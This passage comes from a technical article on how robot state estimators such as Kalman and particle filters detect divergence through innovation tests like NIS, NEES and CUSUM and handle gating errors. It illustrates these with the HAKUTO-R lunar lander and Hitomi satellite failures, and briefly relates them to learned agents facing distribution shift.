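# How robots detect that their picture of the world is wrong and recover safely, and what this suggests for learned agents

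## What a robot believes about the world and how that belief breaks

A mobile robot rarely has an instrument that directly measures its position. Its computer works out the position from wheel rotations, camera images, laser distances, satellite signals and other evidence, and the robot steers by the result. Engineers call this state estimation. It runs in drones, spacecraft, warehouse vehicles and self-driving taxis, and it usually works very well. Its failures are particularly awkward when the computed position is badly wrong but the computed uncertainty stays small.

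Suppose an office robot is waiting in a corridor, and its software's estimate of its position is accurate to within a centimetre. Someone picks the robot up and puts it down in the meeting room next door. Because the wheels have not turned, the robot's record of its own movement shows no change, and the software still places it in the corridor with the same centimetre of uncertainty. If the robot is then ordered to drive two metres forward, it may well hit a table.

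In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) distinguish the kidnapped robot problem from two easier tasks. Position tracking starts from a known pose (position and heading) and corrects small errors. Global localisation starts with no information about the pose, but the robot can accurately represent its situation with a belief that covers the whole building. A kidnapped robot starts from a belief that is narrow and false. Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026) point out in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* that the robot's sensors contradict this belief.

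### State, belief and the two-step cycle

The state is the set of quantities that the robot's software must track. A robot on a flat floor may need only three numbers, two for position and one for heading. A drone needs more. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* describes an early version of the filter used in that open-source autopilot software. This version estimates 22 quantities, including wind speed, the slowly changing errors of the gyroscopes and the strength of the Earth's magnetic field. The state estimate is the computer's best guess at these quantities. The belief is that guess together with the uncertainty the computer assigns to it, usually in the form of a probability distribution. Calling these stored numbers a belief does not imply that the robot has a mind.

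Software of this kind updates the belief in a repeating cycle. In the prediction step it shifts the belief by the movement the robot has just made, according to its wheel sensors or motor commands, and spreads it out a little because wheels slip and motors are imprecise. In the update step it takes a new sensor reading and gives more probability to the states that would explain that reading. With x for the present state and x′ for the previous one, the whole cycle fits on a line:

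belief(x) ∝ p(reading | x) × ∫ p(x | x′, movement) × belief(x′) dx′

The integral is the prediction and the factor in front of it is the update. Engineers call p(x | x′, movement) the motion model and p(reading | x) the sensor model. Thrun and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule and the assumption that earlier readings don't help predict later ones once the present state is known. Their robot's software also treats the errors of separate laser beams as independent, so it can multiply their probabilities. When a visitor standing in front of the robot blocks several beams at once, the software counts one obstruction as several pieces of evidence, which can make the robot falsely confident.

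### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The Kalman filter is an efficient version of this cycle. It keeps the belief as a bell curve, which takes only a best guess and a variance, the square of the standard deviation (roughly the typical error). With several quantities, the variance becomes a table of numbers called the covariance. One quantity is enough to show how the filter works and how it goes wrong.

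Say a robot moves along a straight corridor. The prediction step adds the measured movement to the old estimate, and adds a small amount, the process noise, to the old variance. Call the resulting predicted variance P. A sensor then measures the position with an error of variance R. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the innovation, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K of that difference. K is the gain:

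K = P / (P + R)

corrected estimate = prediction + K × innovation

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The filter's gain is chosen to minimize the variance of the error in the corrected estimate. For any gain K, that variance is (1 − K)²P + K²R, where the P term is the remaining prediction error and the R term is the error added by the sensor. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives K = P / (P + R). The estimate therefore moves halfway to the reading if P and R are equal, and hardly moves if the prediction is much more accurate than the sensor. Gustafsson and Hendeby note in *Kalman Filter Properties* that, for a linear model, this is the best linear unbiased estimator. That result requires P and R to match the actual error variances.

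### A robot 30 centimetres from its estimate

Suppose P is 0.0001 m² (a standard deviation of 1 cm) and R is 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm). The robot is 0.3 m further along the corridor than its estimate, perhaps because someone nudged it with a trolley. For simplicity, assume the sensor returns exactly the true position, so the innovation is 0.3 m. The gain is 0.0001 / 0.0101, or about 0.0099, so the correction is about 3 mm and the estimate is still 29.7 cm out.

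Given the inputs, 3 mm is the right answer. If the estimate were accurate to 1 cm, and a sensor that typically errs by 10 cm gave a reading 30 cm away from it, that reading would most likely be bad and it would be sensible to disregard nearly all of it. But P is wrong, because the estimate is not that accurate.

The filter then lowers P further, to about 0.000099 m², using a formula that does not contain the innovation. The value of a reading affects the estimate but not the variance, as Gustafsson and Hendeby observe, so an engineer could compute every variance before the robot sets off. A reading that contradicts the prediction by 30 cm shrinks the stated uncertainty exactly as much as one that confirms it. The table shows what happens as the robot stands still and takes more readings of its true position, with no process noise.

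| Readings so far | Real error | Stated standard deviation | Error ÷ stated deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 cm | 1.00 cm | 30 |
| 1 | 29.7 cm | 0.995 cm | 30 |
| 10 | 27.3 cm | 0.95 cm | 29 |
| 100 | 15.0 cm | 0.71 cm | 21 |
| 900 | 3.0 cm | 0.32 cm | 9.5 |

Process noise helps because it keeps P from shrinking. If each prediction step adds about 1 mm of uncertainty (as a standard deviation), the gain stays at 0.0099 and half the error is gone after about 70 readings. At ten readings a second, that takes seven seconds, during which a robot moving at walking pace covers about ten metres with its position estimate off by 15 to 30 cm. Engineers therefore run a separate check on the innovations, commonly using a statistic called the normalised innovation squared (NIS), instead of relying on the update alone.

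### Beliefs with more than one peak

A bell curve has one peak, so a Kalman filter cannot represent "either this corridor or the identical one upstairs". A particle filter can, because it represents the belief by many weighted guesses, called particles, each a complete candidate pose. In the prediction step, the software moves every particle by the measured movement plus a random error. In the update step, it weights each particle by how well the new reading fits that pose, then draws a new set in which heavily weighted particles tend to appear several times and lightly weighted ones tend to disappear. The probability is high where the particles cluster.

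This suits a robot that starts with no idea where it is, with particles spread all over the map. But the particle filter can also become overconfident. After an hour of successful tracking, the particles all sit around one pose, and if someone then moves the robot, there may be no particle near the new pose for the weighting to favour. The Kalman filter in the corridor was slowly approaching the true position, whereas the particle filter may never reach it unless the program adds particles elsewhere. Thrun and colleagues also describe how the basic method does badly when the sensor is too accurate. With a noise-free sensor it fails outright, because practically no randomly placed particle matches the reading exactly.

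### Divergence

The robot in the corridor is an example of divergence, in which the real error grows far beyond the uncertainty the filter calculates. Aerospace engineers ran into this problem soon after they adopted the filter. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960, and *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace* (McGee and Schmidt, 1985) places its first publicly known application at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. *Effect of Accuracy Limitations in the Airborne Digital Computer on the Convergence* (Holick, 1963), written at Hughes Aircraft, was already analysing how a computer's round-off errors would affect estimates of position and velocity in midcourse flight.

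A Kalman filter can also go wrong because its model is faulty. In *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, Price (1968) worked out how the filter's actual error develops when its motion model and noise figures are wrong, and under what conditions that error stays bounded. In *Adaptive filtering*, Jazwinski (1969) presented a method for preventing the divergence that engineers had observed in orbit determination. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that the mean-square error can grow without limit under certain conditions. It also showed that adding process noise, the obvious remedy given the corridor example, corrects only some of these cases.

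A filter can become overconfident even when its sensors are good and its models correct. The Kalman filter assumes that readings vary linearly with the state. Real readings often follow a curve, which the extended Kalman filter, the usual version on vehicles, replaces with its tangent at the current estimate. For example, a robot may be about 10 m from a radio beacon, with a sideways position that is uncertain by 2 m. A 2 m sideways error changes the distance to the beacon by about 20 cm, but the tangent is flat there, so the filter predicts no change. If the ranging sensor is accurate to 1 cm, the filter treats the 20 cm as an error along the line to the beacon, wrongly shifts its estimate by about that much, and then reports an uncertainty of about 1 cm in that direction.

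In the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) credit Denham and Pines with showing in 1966 that this approximation could be inadequate. Engineers preparing for Shuttle flights in the early 1970s then noted that, as a result, when initial errors were large and measurements were very precise, the covariance fell faster than the real errors did. The filter then began to disregard new readings even when the innovations were relatively large. Their remedy, underweighting, makes each correction smaller so that the stated uncertainty falls more slowly. The Shuttle used it, as did Artemis I much later. Carpenter and D'Souza report that nobody has ever attributed a failure to an extended Kalman filter in dozens of missions of the Gemini and Apollo era, well over a hundred Shuttle flights and numerous robotic missions. This is strong evidence that careful practice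 can contain divergence, at least where the physics is well understood and specialists have years to tune the filter.

### Ways for a belief to break

Round-off and curvature are faults in the calculation. Other causes lie outside it and are hard to tell apart because several of them make innovations larger than they should be.

A sensor may fail outright, return an occasional wild value or drift. The cheap gyroscopes in small drones drift as they warm up, so ArduPilot's filter estimates the drift along with its other quantities. A less visible fault arises when a sensor has its own internal filter, as satellite receivers may. Its successive errors are then correlated, but the Kalman filter assumes they are independent and so counts the same mistake repeatedly as new evidence. Carpenter and D'Souza caution that this promotes divergence in practice, though engineers often dismiss it as an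 academic detail.

A robot with working sensors can still have a wrong motion model, which means it does not move as the prediction step assumes. For example, its wheels might spin on a wet floor, or a drone might pick up a load that its model leaves out. Robots that track their motion by camera can accumulate error even when nothing is broken, because each pose estimate builds on the one before. Berntzen and colleagues say this drift is a particular problem in plain or repetitive surroundings.

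Suddenly moving a robot, or kidnapping it, makes its belief about its position false but leaves its models and sensors as good as before. The opposite happens when the surroundings change and the map becomes outdated while the belief is still correct. For example, a robot that matches laser readings to a stored floor plan may have an excellent estimate of its position until somebody stacks pallets in front of a wall. The readings then no longer match what the floor plan predicts for that position, and each update pulls the estimate away from the truth.

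Sometimes the robot has too little information to estimate its state. Thrun and colleagues show the probabilities that a single laser scan assigns to poses on a building map, and most of the probability lies along two bands running through the main corridor. The scan narrows down the robot's distance from the walls but not its position along the corridor. Engineers call a state observable if the readings could, in principle, determine it. Suppose the state consists of position and a constant speed, with readings one second apart. A position sensor measures the starting position first, then the starting position plus one second of travel, which is enough to solve for both. A speed sensor measures only the speed each time, so no number of readings will reveal where the robot started. A sound filter represents this missing information as a large variance, so the belief is vague but not false.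 Harm arises when software acts on the estimate and ignores the variance.

These causes call for different repairs. Gustafsson and Hendeby recommend redesigning the filter when the motion or sensor model is wrong, and restarting it after sensor errors or numerical problems. A restart is enough for a displaced robot, but it would not help a robot in a rearranged building, which would match the same readings to the same outdated floor plan.

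### From lost robots to learned agents

Instead of hand-written equations, many newer machines use a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns observations into actions, such as camera images into robot arm movements. A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe next. The Kalman filter's motion and sensor models together form a hand-written world model, while a learned agent's world model is a trained network. Learned agents are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions they trained on and those they meet. Engineers call an individual case of this out-of-distribution, as when an arm that has practised only on matt cardboard boxes meets one wrapped in shiny plastic film.

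The network's situation resembles the kidnapped robot's. It returns an action for the shiny box just as it did for the cardboard ones, and that action may not show that the image was unusual. However, a Kalman filter computes a variance and an innovation on every cycle, which engineers can use to detect failures. A policy that maps images straight to actions need not compute either, so engineers have to build failure detectors for it separately.

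A lost robot recovers in five steps. It must detect that its predictions and readings no longer agree, attribute the disagreement to the sensor or to its belief, widen the belief so that new readings can change it again, fall back to behaviour that is safe with less knowledge, and return to normal work once it has found its true state. The question for learned agents is whether each step has a working counterpart when the policy or world model comes from training. The return to normal work looks hardest to carry over. A lost robot has a true position and usually a map on which to find it, but it is much less clear what a robot arm in front of an unfamiliar box should search for.

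## Detecting that predictions and sensors no longer agree

The corridor robot's filter barely reacted to the 30 cm nudge, but it had computed an innovation of 0.3 m and two variances that engineers can use to work out how large an innovation should normally be. Most failure detectors for Kalman filters compare the actual innovation with this normal size.

### The NIS test

The sensor's reading is the true position plus the sensor's error, and the prediction is the true position plus the prediction's error. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true position:

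innovation = sensor error − prediction error

The robot can therefore run the test without knowing where it really is. If the two errors are independent and average zero, their variances add up, so the innovation should have variance S:

S = P + R

NIS = innovation² / S

If the errors also follow bell curves, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard bell-curve variable. The NIS then averages 1, and it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of tests and 6.63 in 1%.

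In the corridor, S is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 m², so a typical innovation is about 10 cm. The 30 cm innovation gives an NIS of 0.09 / 0.0101, or about 8.9. A healthy filter produces a value that high about once in 350 tests. Because 8.9 exceeds the threshold of 6.63, the alarm sounds on the first reading, although the estimate has barely moved. The example used a noise-free reading; with the sensor's usual 10 cm errors, the first reading would trigger the alarm about two times in three. A faulty sensor that was off by 30 cm would produce the same 8.9, so the robot needs a separate step to decide whether the estimate or the sensor is wrong.

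Many sensors return several numbers at once. The innovation is then a list of differences, and S is a table that also records how those differences should vary together. If the matrix H converts a state into the reading it should produce, the formulas become:

S = H P Hᵀ + R

NIS = innovationᵀ S⁻¹ innovation

Gustafsson and Hendeby give the corresponding chi-square distribution, which has one degree of freedom for each number in the reading. They recommend testing each sensor separately.

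The inverse of S matters because some combinations of differences are much more suspicious than others. Suppose a robot points two rangefinders at the same wall. Its position is uncertain by about 0.95 m and each rangefinder by about 0.32 m, so each innovation has a variance of 1 m² and the two have a covariance of 0.9 m². If both rangefinders read 1 m more than predicted, the robot is probably just 1 m further from the wall than it thought, and the NIS is 1.05. If one reads 1 m more than predicted and the other 1 m less, no position explains both readings, and the NIS is 20, which is above the 99% threshold of 9.21 for two numbers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the readings that pass such a test as forming an ellipse around the predicted one, and in this example the ellipse is long and thin.

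### Checking the belief against the truth

During development, engineers can often obtain the true state and test the belief directly. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) replaces the innovation with the actual error of the estimate, and S with the filter's own covariance P:

NEES = errorᵀ P⁻¹ error

For a sound filter, the normalized estimation error squared follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per estimated quantity. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that calculating it requires a simulation or an external system that measures the true state.

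For the displaced corridor robot, the NEES is 0.09 / 0.0001 = 900, when it should average 1. The NIS was only 8.9 because the sensor's variance makes up 99% of S. When a sensor is noisy, an error that is enormous relative to the stated uncertainty can produce only a moderately unusual innovation.

A single run is weak evidence, so engineers average the NEES over many simulated runs, as *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) does. With 50 independent runs of a filter that estimates four quantities, the average should fall between about 3.3 and 4.8 95% of the time. A higher average suggests that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one suggests that it is too cautious. The NIS, averaged in the same way and divided by the number of values in each reading, should be about 1. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*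 (2021) takes a result above 1 as a sign of overconfidence or bias.

### Choosing a threshold

A robot that runs ten tests a second will exceed a 99% threshold by chance about six times a minute. Engineers usually choose the false-alarm rate they can accept and calculate the threshold from it. One false alarm in 1,000 hours means one in 36 million tests, or a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per test, which puts the threshold near 31. The table shows how this threshold affects detection in the corridor.

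| Threshold | False alarms at 10 tests a second | Innovation needed | Chance that one noisy reading reveals the 30 cm error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 | 30 a minute | 20 cm | 85% |
| 6.63 | 6 a minute | 26 cm | 66% |
| 10.83 | 36 an hour | 33 cm | 38% |
| 19.5 | 1 in 3 hours | 44 cm | 8% |
| 31 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 56 cm | 0.5% |

With the last threshold, the alarm would most likely never sound, because the filter would slowly correct the error before a reading was extreme enough. *FusionCore* (2026), a filter for robots that run the ROS 2 software framework, uses thresholds of 10.83 for a heading measurement and 16.27 for a three-number satellite position. It uses them for gating, which means it discards only the reading that exceeds the threshold, and it can do this fairly often. An alarm that stops the robot needs a much lower false-alarm rate. Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting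 Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, allowed a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per test for an aircraft filter that tested once a second, which comes to 0.86 false alarms a day.

These rates depend on assumptions that matter most in the far tail of the distribution. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) takes the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of tests between false alarms, and its derivation for the chi-square test treats successive tests as independent. If one disturbance affects many readings in a row, alarms come in bursts. The variances must also be right. If innovations are typically 10% larger than the filter predicts, the threshold of 31 gives a false alarm about every 60 hours instead of every 1,000. Quartararo and Langel add that real errors may not follow a bell curve, for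 example when satellite signals reach the receiver by reflection. A threshold near 31 is therefore a starting point, and engineers need long fault-free recordings to measure the actual false-alarm rate.

They can also wait for several alarms in a row. With the threshold at 6.63, three consecutive false alarms should occur about once in 28 hours if the tests are independent. The displaced robot would usually produce three in a row within a second, so this rule works far better here than a very high threshold. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a fault detector that uses this kind of delay and moves a robot back towards healthy status only after a run of samples without alarms.

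### Adding up weak evidence

Some faults rarely produce an extreme reading. Suppose a worn sensor doubles the variance of the innovations. The NIS then averages 2, and a single test at the 99% threshold catches the fault only 7% of the time. Summing the last 50 values works much better. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) explains, for time averages, that the sum over a window of K readings follows a chi-square distribution with K times as many degrees of freedom. For 50 single-number readings, the 99% threshold is about 76, or 1.52 per reading, and the worn sensor's sum exceeds it about 89% of the time. The window can delay detection by up to five seconds at ten readings a second. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a moving average for each sensor to expose slow degradation.

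A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) does without a fixed window. It keeps a running total that grows when the NIS is higher than some allowance and shrinks when it is lower, but never falls below zero:

total ← max(0, total + NIS − allowance)

With an allowance of 1.5, the total for a healthy filter falls by an average of half a point per reading and stays near zero. The total for the worn sensor rises by half a point per reading, so it takes about 40 readings to reach an alarm threshold of 20 and about 80 to reach 40. *From Static to Dynamic Tag Population Estimation* (2015) applies such a test to an extended Kalman filter that counts radio tags, and also describes how a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

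That version keeps separate totals for upward and downward changes. Keeping the sign, which squaring discards, makes a constant bias easier to detect. Suppose every innovation is shifted by half a standard deviation. Over 100 readings, the expected sum of NIS values rises from 100 to 125, an increase of less than two standard deviations of that sum. The signed average shifts by five of its own standard deviations.

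Quartararo and Langel show that adding up all the evidence since the start of the mission makes a fault test unreliable, because a small error in the assumed variance accumulates too. In their calculation, a variance set 4% too low eventually gave about a hundred times the intended number of false alarms. A variance set 4% too high made false alarms about a thousand times less likely, which also makes real faults harder to detect. A new fault is also harder to detect after a long quiet period, because the threshold for the total keeps rising to allow for the noise in every reading so far.

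Their alternative runs tests over 60 windows at once, from ten seconds to ten minutes long, alongside the ordinary single-reading test. Each test gets an equal share of the allowed false alarms, and any one can raise the alarm. *Systems and Methods for fault detection in Kalman filter estimation* (2025), a patent owned by their employer, MITRE, builds on this method and covers monitors that accumulate a test statistic over different periods.

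Quartararo and Langel tried the bank on a simulated aircraft with satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. After 20 minutes, the satellite signals began to pull the reported height away from the truth at an increasing rate. With good aviation-grade inertial sensors and a fault that would reach 500 m after ten minutes, the bank's best detection rate over 100 runs was 100%, compared with 8% for the unlimited total and 2% for the single-reading test. The bank needed 130 seconds to detect the fault in 99% of runs, by which time the fault had grown to 23 m. When the fault grew half as fast, the bank's best detection rate was only 8%. With cheaper tactical-grade sensors, the bank almost never detected even a fault that would reach 1,000 m in ten minutes. The extra windows help a lot, but only if an independent source of motion data is accurate enough to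 show that the signal is wrong.

### The particle-filter counterpart

A particle filter has no single predicted reading to subtract. Its software can instead average the likelihoods from which it computes the particles' weights. The average estimates how probable the reading was under the whole belief:

average likelihood = (1/N) × Σ p(reading | particle i)

After a kidnapping, every particle may fit the sensor reading badly, which lowers the average weight. The software has to calculate this average before rescaling the weights to add up to 1, because after rescaling, a set of uniformly bad particles looks the same as a set of good ones.

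The drop can be very large. If every particle predicts a distance three standard deviations from the measured one, a bell-curve sensor model gives about one ninetieth of the peak likelihood. With four such sensors and independent errors, the product is about one part in 66 million. Yet the raw figure has no universal threshold. For a Kalman filter with a single-number reading, the connection with the NIS is exact:

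−2 ln p(reading) = NIS + ln(2πS)

The second term depends on how spread out the predicted readings are, and the NIS omits it. A particle filter's average includes it, so a low average may only mean that the robot has entered a place where its readings are harder to predict. Engineers therefore compare the average with its recent values. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026), about a drone that locates itself with four range sensors, treats the filter as having diverged when a short-term average falls below a long-term one.

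Engineers who know the robot's true position can also test the particles' spread. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) picks a random direction at each step and checks whether the true position along it lies within the central 90% of the particles. A score falls slightly if it does and rises if it does not, by factors chosen so that the score does not rise on average for a well-calibrated filter. If the score ever passes 20, the test flags the filter as overconfident. A filter that meets the calibration condition at every step has at most a 5% chance of ever being flagged, however often engineers check. This bound holds even though successive beliefs closely resemble one another, which would invalidate an ordinary test that treated 500 samples as independent.

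In Valentin's simulation, the robot drifted in a way that its motion model did not include. The monitor flagged none of the 20 runs with half the baseline drift, 3 of 20 with the baseline drift and 9 of 20 with double. It flagged more runs as the drift grew, but it still missed 11 of the 20 runs with double drift, even though its test used the robot's true position.

### Faults that leave the innovations looking normal

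A slow sensor drift is hard to detect because the filter follows it. If the corridor robot stands still, with enough process noise to hold the gain at 0.0099, and its position sensor drifts by 1 mm a second, then at ten readings a second the drift is 0.1 mm per reading. The average innovation settles at the drift per reading divided by the gain, or about 1 cm. Against the usual 10 cm of noise, this raises the average NIS from 1 to 1.01. After ten minutes the estimate is 59 cm wrong, and the filter still reports an uncertainty of about 1 cm. Averaging the signed innovations would take about 2,500 readings to give a result five standard deviations of that average from zero, and by then the error would be around 25 cm.

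The same mechanism can make an existing alarm fade. In Quartararo and Langel's analysis with tactical-grade sensors, the chance of detecting some faults rose for about 100 seconds and then fell, because the filter kept absorbing the faulty readings and its predictions came to match them.

*An Extension to the Kalman filter for an Improved Detection*, by Benazera and Narasimhan at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a detector designed to avoid this feedback. It takes the estimate from several steps ago, projects it forward without using any later readings, and compares the result with the present readings and estimate. When a simulated thermostat failed to switch off, the detector caught the fault almost at once. But it needed a lot of computation for systems with many quantities, and it performed poorly where motion was uncertain and sensors were precise. Benazera and Narasimhan did not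 adopt it in their own diagnosis software.

They also point out that high measurement noise can make even a large innovation look acceptable. If the corridor sensor's stated error were 1 m instead of 10 cm, the 30 cm innovation would give an NIS of 0.09, and the 99% alarm would not trigger until the disagreement reached 2.6 m. Engineers commonly raise the noise figures to keep a filter from becoming overconfident, but doing so also makes the alarm less sensitive. An average NIS far below 1 is a warning that they have raised them too far.

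A filter can have a low NIS and still be overconfident. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel, 2026) describes a simulated mobile-phone base station that tracks a drone by its radio reflections. The filter's NIS averaged 0.55 where a sound filter would average 3, which suggests excessive caution. Only comparison with the drone's true position revealed that the filter was badly overconfident, with an average NEES of 23.29 where it should have been 4. One reason was that the distance measurements were consistently about 8 m too short but varied by only 2.3 m. Because they agreed with one another, each made the filter more confident in the same mistake. Changing the assumed sensor noise could not correct both statistics, since raising it would lower the NIS further and lowering it would raise the NEES.

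Correlated errors can also go undetected. If two satellite signals pass through the same patch of disturbed atmosphere, their errors tend to rise and fall together. A filter that wrongly treats these errors as independent can still produce innovations that each have the right average and variance, and the usual sum of squares then has the right average too.

Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, propose a test for this. Their monitor first rescales the innovations so that, if the filter's model is right, each has variance 1 and none are correlated. It then computes the actual covariance table C from the last L readings of M numbers each. The statistic, slightly rearranged, is:

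Λ = L × (trace(C) − ln det(C) − M)

The trace of C is the sum of the variances, and the determinant shrinks when the innovations are correlated. Λ is zero if C is exactly what the model predicts. For large L, Λ follows a chi-square distribution with M(M + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. With 100 pairs of innovations whose variances are 1 and whose correlation is 0.5, Λ is 28.8, well above the 99% threshold of 11.3.

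Haydon and Brashar drew such pairs at random in 100,000 trials. Their monitor detected the correlation in 99% of them, while the single-reading and summed tests each detected it in under 2%. In a second simulation, a receiver measured its distance to two satellites once a second, and the errors had a correlation of 0.9 that the filter did not account for. The monitor had flagged all 100 runs by 26 seconds, while the summed test was flagging only about 6% at any given time. Both simulations had only two channels, and correlation was the only fault. The monitor also needs a window containing several times as many readings as there are channels, and it raised some false alarms in the first ten seconds. It detects errors shared between channels at one moment. To detect errors that persist from one reading to the next, engineers can multiply successive rescaled innovations and check that the products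 average close to zero.

Finally, a wrong position estimate may predict the same sensor readings as the correct one. Suppose someone moves a robot 5 m along a featureless corridor and its laser measures only the side walls. The innovation is zero before and after the move, so no threshold would detect the error. Gurung and colleagues' base station had the same problem with height, because it could not determine height from one transmitter and a receiver that measures only horizontal angles. Their basic tracker assumed a height of 55 m. Adding either a second transmitter or a receiver that also measures vertical angles reduced the spread of the final height estimates over five runs from 12.7 m to 0.2 m. The estimates from the runs with the improved receiver were still about 6 m wrong, even though they agreed closely.

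Gustafsson and Hendeby suggest monitoring the covariance for this problem. That works for a robot that starts out lost, because its covariance stays large. But a kidnapped robot still has the small covariance from before it was moved, and in the featureless corridor that covariance grows only as fast as the process noise allows.

Innovations can also be normal when the robot is in trouble, because the filter may still be estimating its state correctly. For example, a filter that tracks progress can correctly estimate that a robot stuck against a doorstep is making none. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* therefore adds a rule that flags a robot as stalled when its estimated rate of progress stays near zero for a set number of samples, even if every NIS test passes.

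## Deciding whether the sensor or the belief is wrong

A large innovation does not show whether the sensor or the belief is wrong, but the robot should ignore the reading in the first case and let it override the belief in the second. Most navigation software is built to trust the belief over the reading.

### Gating and how it locks in an error

It does so by gating. When a reading's NIS is above the threshold, the software discards it and carries the prediction forward unchanged. This works well against isolated outliers. If a laser beam in the corridor passed through an open door and returned a distance 50 m too long, a filter with a gain of 0.0099 and no gate would shift its estimate by half a metre.

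Carpenter and D'Souza explain that a linear filter does not need a gate but an extended Kalman filter does, even if its sensors are exactly as noisy as it assumes. This is because a large innovation produces a large correction, and the filter's tangent approximation is accurate only for small corrections. Spacecraft engineers still rely on such tests. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (2025) describes a lightweight, "memoryless" module that screens measurements statistically. A memoryless test takes little compute, but it keeps no record of earlier rejections, so another part of the software has to count them.

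Gates sometimes reject accurate readings because they arrive late, as *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out for fast-moving vehicles. If a drone flies at 15 m/s and its computer takes 0.2 s to process a camera image, the resulting position was correct when the image was taken but is now 3 m behind the drone.

The problem is more serious when the belief is false. Suppose someone moves the corridor robot by 1 m, and its filter has a gate at 10.83, which rejects innovations above 33 cm. Without the gate, the filter would reduce the error to 10 cm in 23 seconds. With the gate, it discards every reading. The gate then widens only as process noise increases the filter's stated uncertainty, and at 1 mm per step, a 1 m innovation would take 2.3 hours to pass. In practice, sensor noise would usually bring one reading within the gate after about 50 minutes.

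In *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a thread on a drone software forum, a user asks about this trap, and someone replies that the filter's growing covariance will widen the gate until it accepts valid satellite data. That is right in principle, but it may take longer than the vehicle can safely wait.

### A lander 5 km above the ground

On 26 April 2023 the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander began its descent to the Moon from an altitude of about 100 km. Its computer tracked altitude with inertial sensors and a laser rangefinder, and SpaceNews reports that their readings had come to agree. Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. According to ispace (2023), the Japanese company that operated the mission, the ground there drops by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The software classified the gap between the measured altitude and its own estimate as a sensor fault and rejected the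 rangefinder's readings from then on.

The rest of the sequence ran as programmed. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, upright, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. The cliff accounts for 3 km of that error, and ispace does not explain the rest. The lander kept descending at about 1 m/s until it ran out of fuel and fell. At that speed, 5 km would have taken more than 80 minutes. It hit the surface at more than 100 m/s, which in lunar gravity implies a fall of at least 3 km.

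The gate was meant to protect against a broken rangefinder. It became dangerous when ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. The original site was a plain with few craters, and the later simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The sensor was working, but the software's prediction did not allow for a cliff.

Drones can have a smaller version of the same problem. The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a drone that climbs a slope at a constant height above the ground. The accelerometers register the climb but the range finder's distance stays the same, so the filter may reject the range finder.

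### How Hitomi spun itself apart

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory that broke up in orbit less than six weeks after launch in February 2016. It worked out its orientation from gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns. Gyroscopes measure rotation with a small, steady error called a bias. Hitomi's Kalman filter estimated this bias by comparing the gyroscopes with the star tracker, so that Hitomi could rely on the gyroscopes alone whenever the Earth blocked the stars. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency JAXA, reconstructs the failure from partial telemetry and simulations. All times are Japanese time on 26 March.

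At about 03:22, while out of contact with the ground, the satellite finished turning towards a new target. The star tracker locked on at about 04:10, after the Earth had left its view, and the software reset the filter with a high gain. The designers had chosen a high gain so that the estimates would settle quickly and leave more time for observing. The high gain made the bias estimate jump at first, but after earlier turns, steady star data had brought the estimate back down.

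This time the tracker lost its lock almost immediately, probably because too few bright stars were in view, and the bias estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software corrected the gyroscope readings for this false bias and calculated that the motionless satellite was turning. It used the reaction wheels (flywheels that turn the satellite by spinning the other way) to cancel this apparent rotation. The satellite therefore began to turn at about 21.7 degrees an hour, while its estimated orientation stayed on target.

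By 04:14 the star tracker was working again. But the software rejected star data that differed from the estimate by more than 1 degree, and the estimate drifted that far in less than three minutes. The software kept rejecting correct data for nearly six hours. JAXA says the rule was there because star trackers occasionally produce bad values and gyroscopes are fairly accurate on their own.

Hitomi also had a safe mode for when the Sun was at the wrong angle. It carried a sun sensor, but the software calculated the Sun's angle from the estimated orientation, so the check relied on the estimate it was supposed to test. The designers decided against using the sensor for this check because its accurate field of view was 20 degrees, while normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off-centre, and they wanted to avoid needless interruptions. They also considered an automatic alarm for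 continued rejection of star data, but instead relied on ground staff to watch a counter in the telemetry. The project did not communicate that procedure properly.

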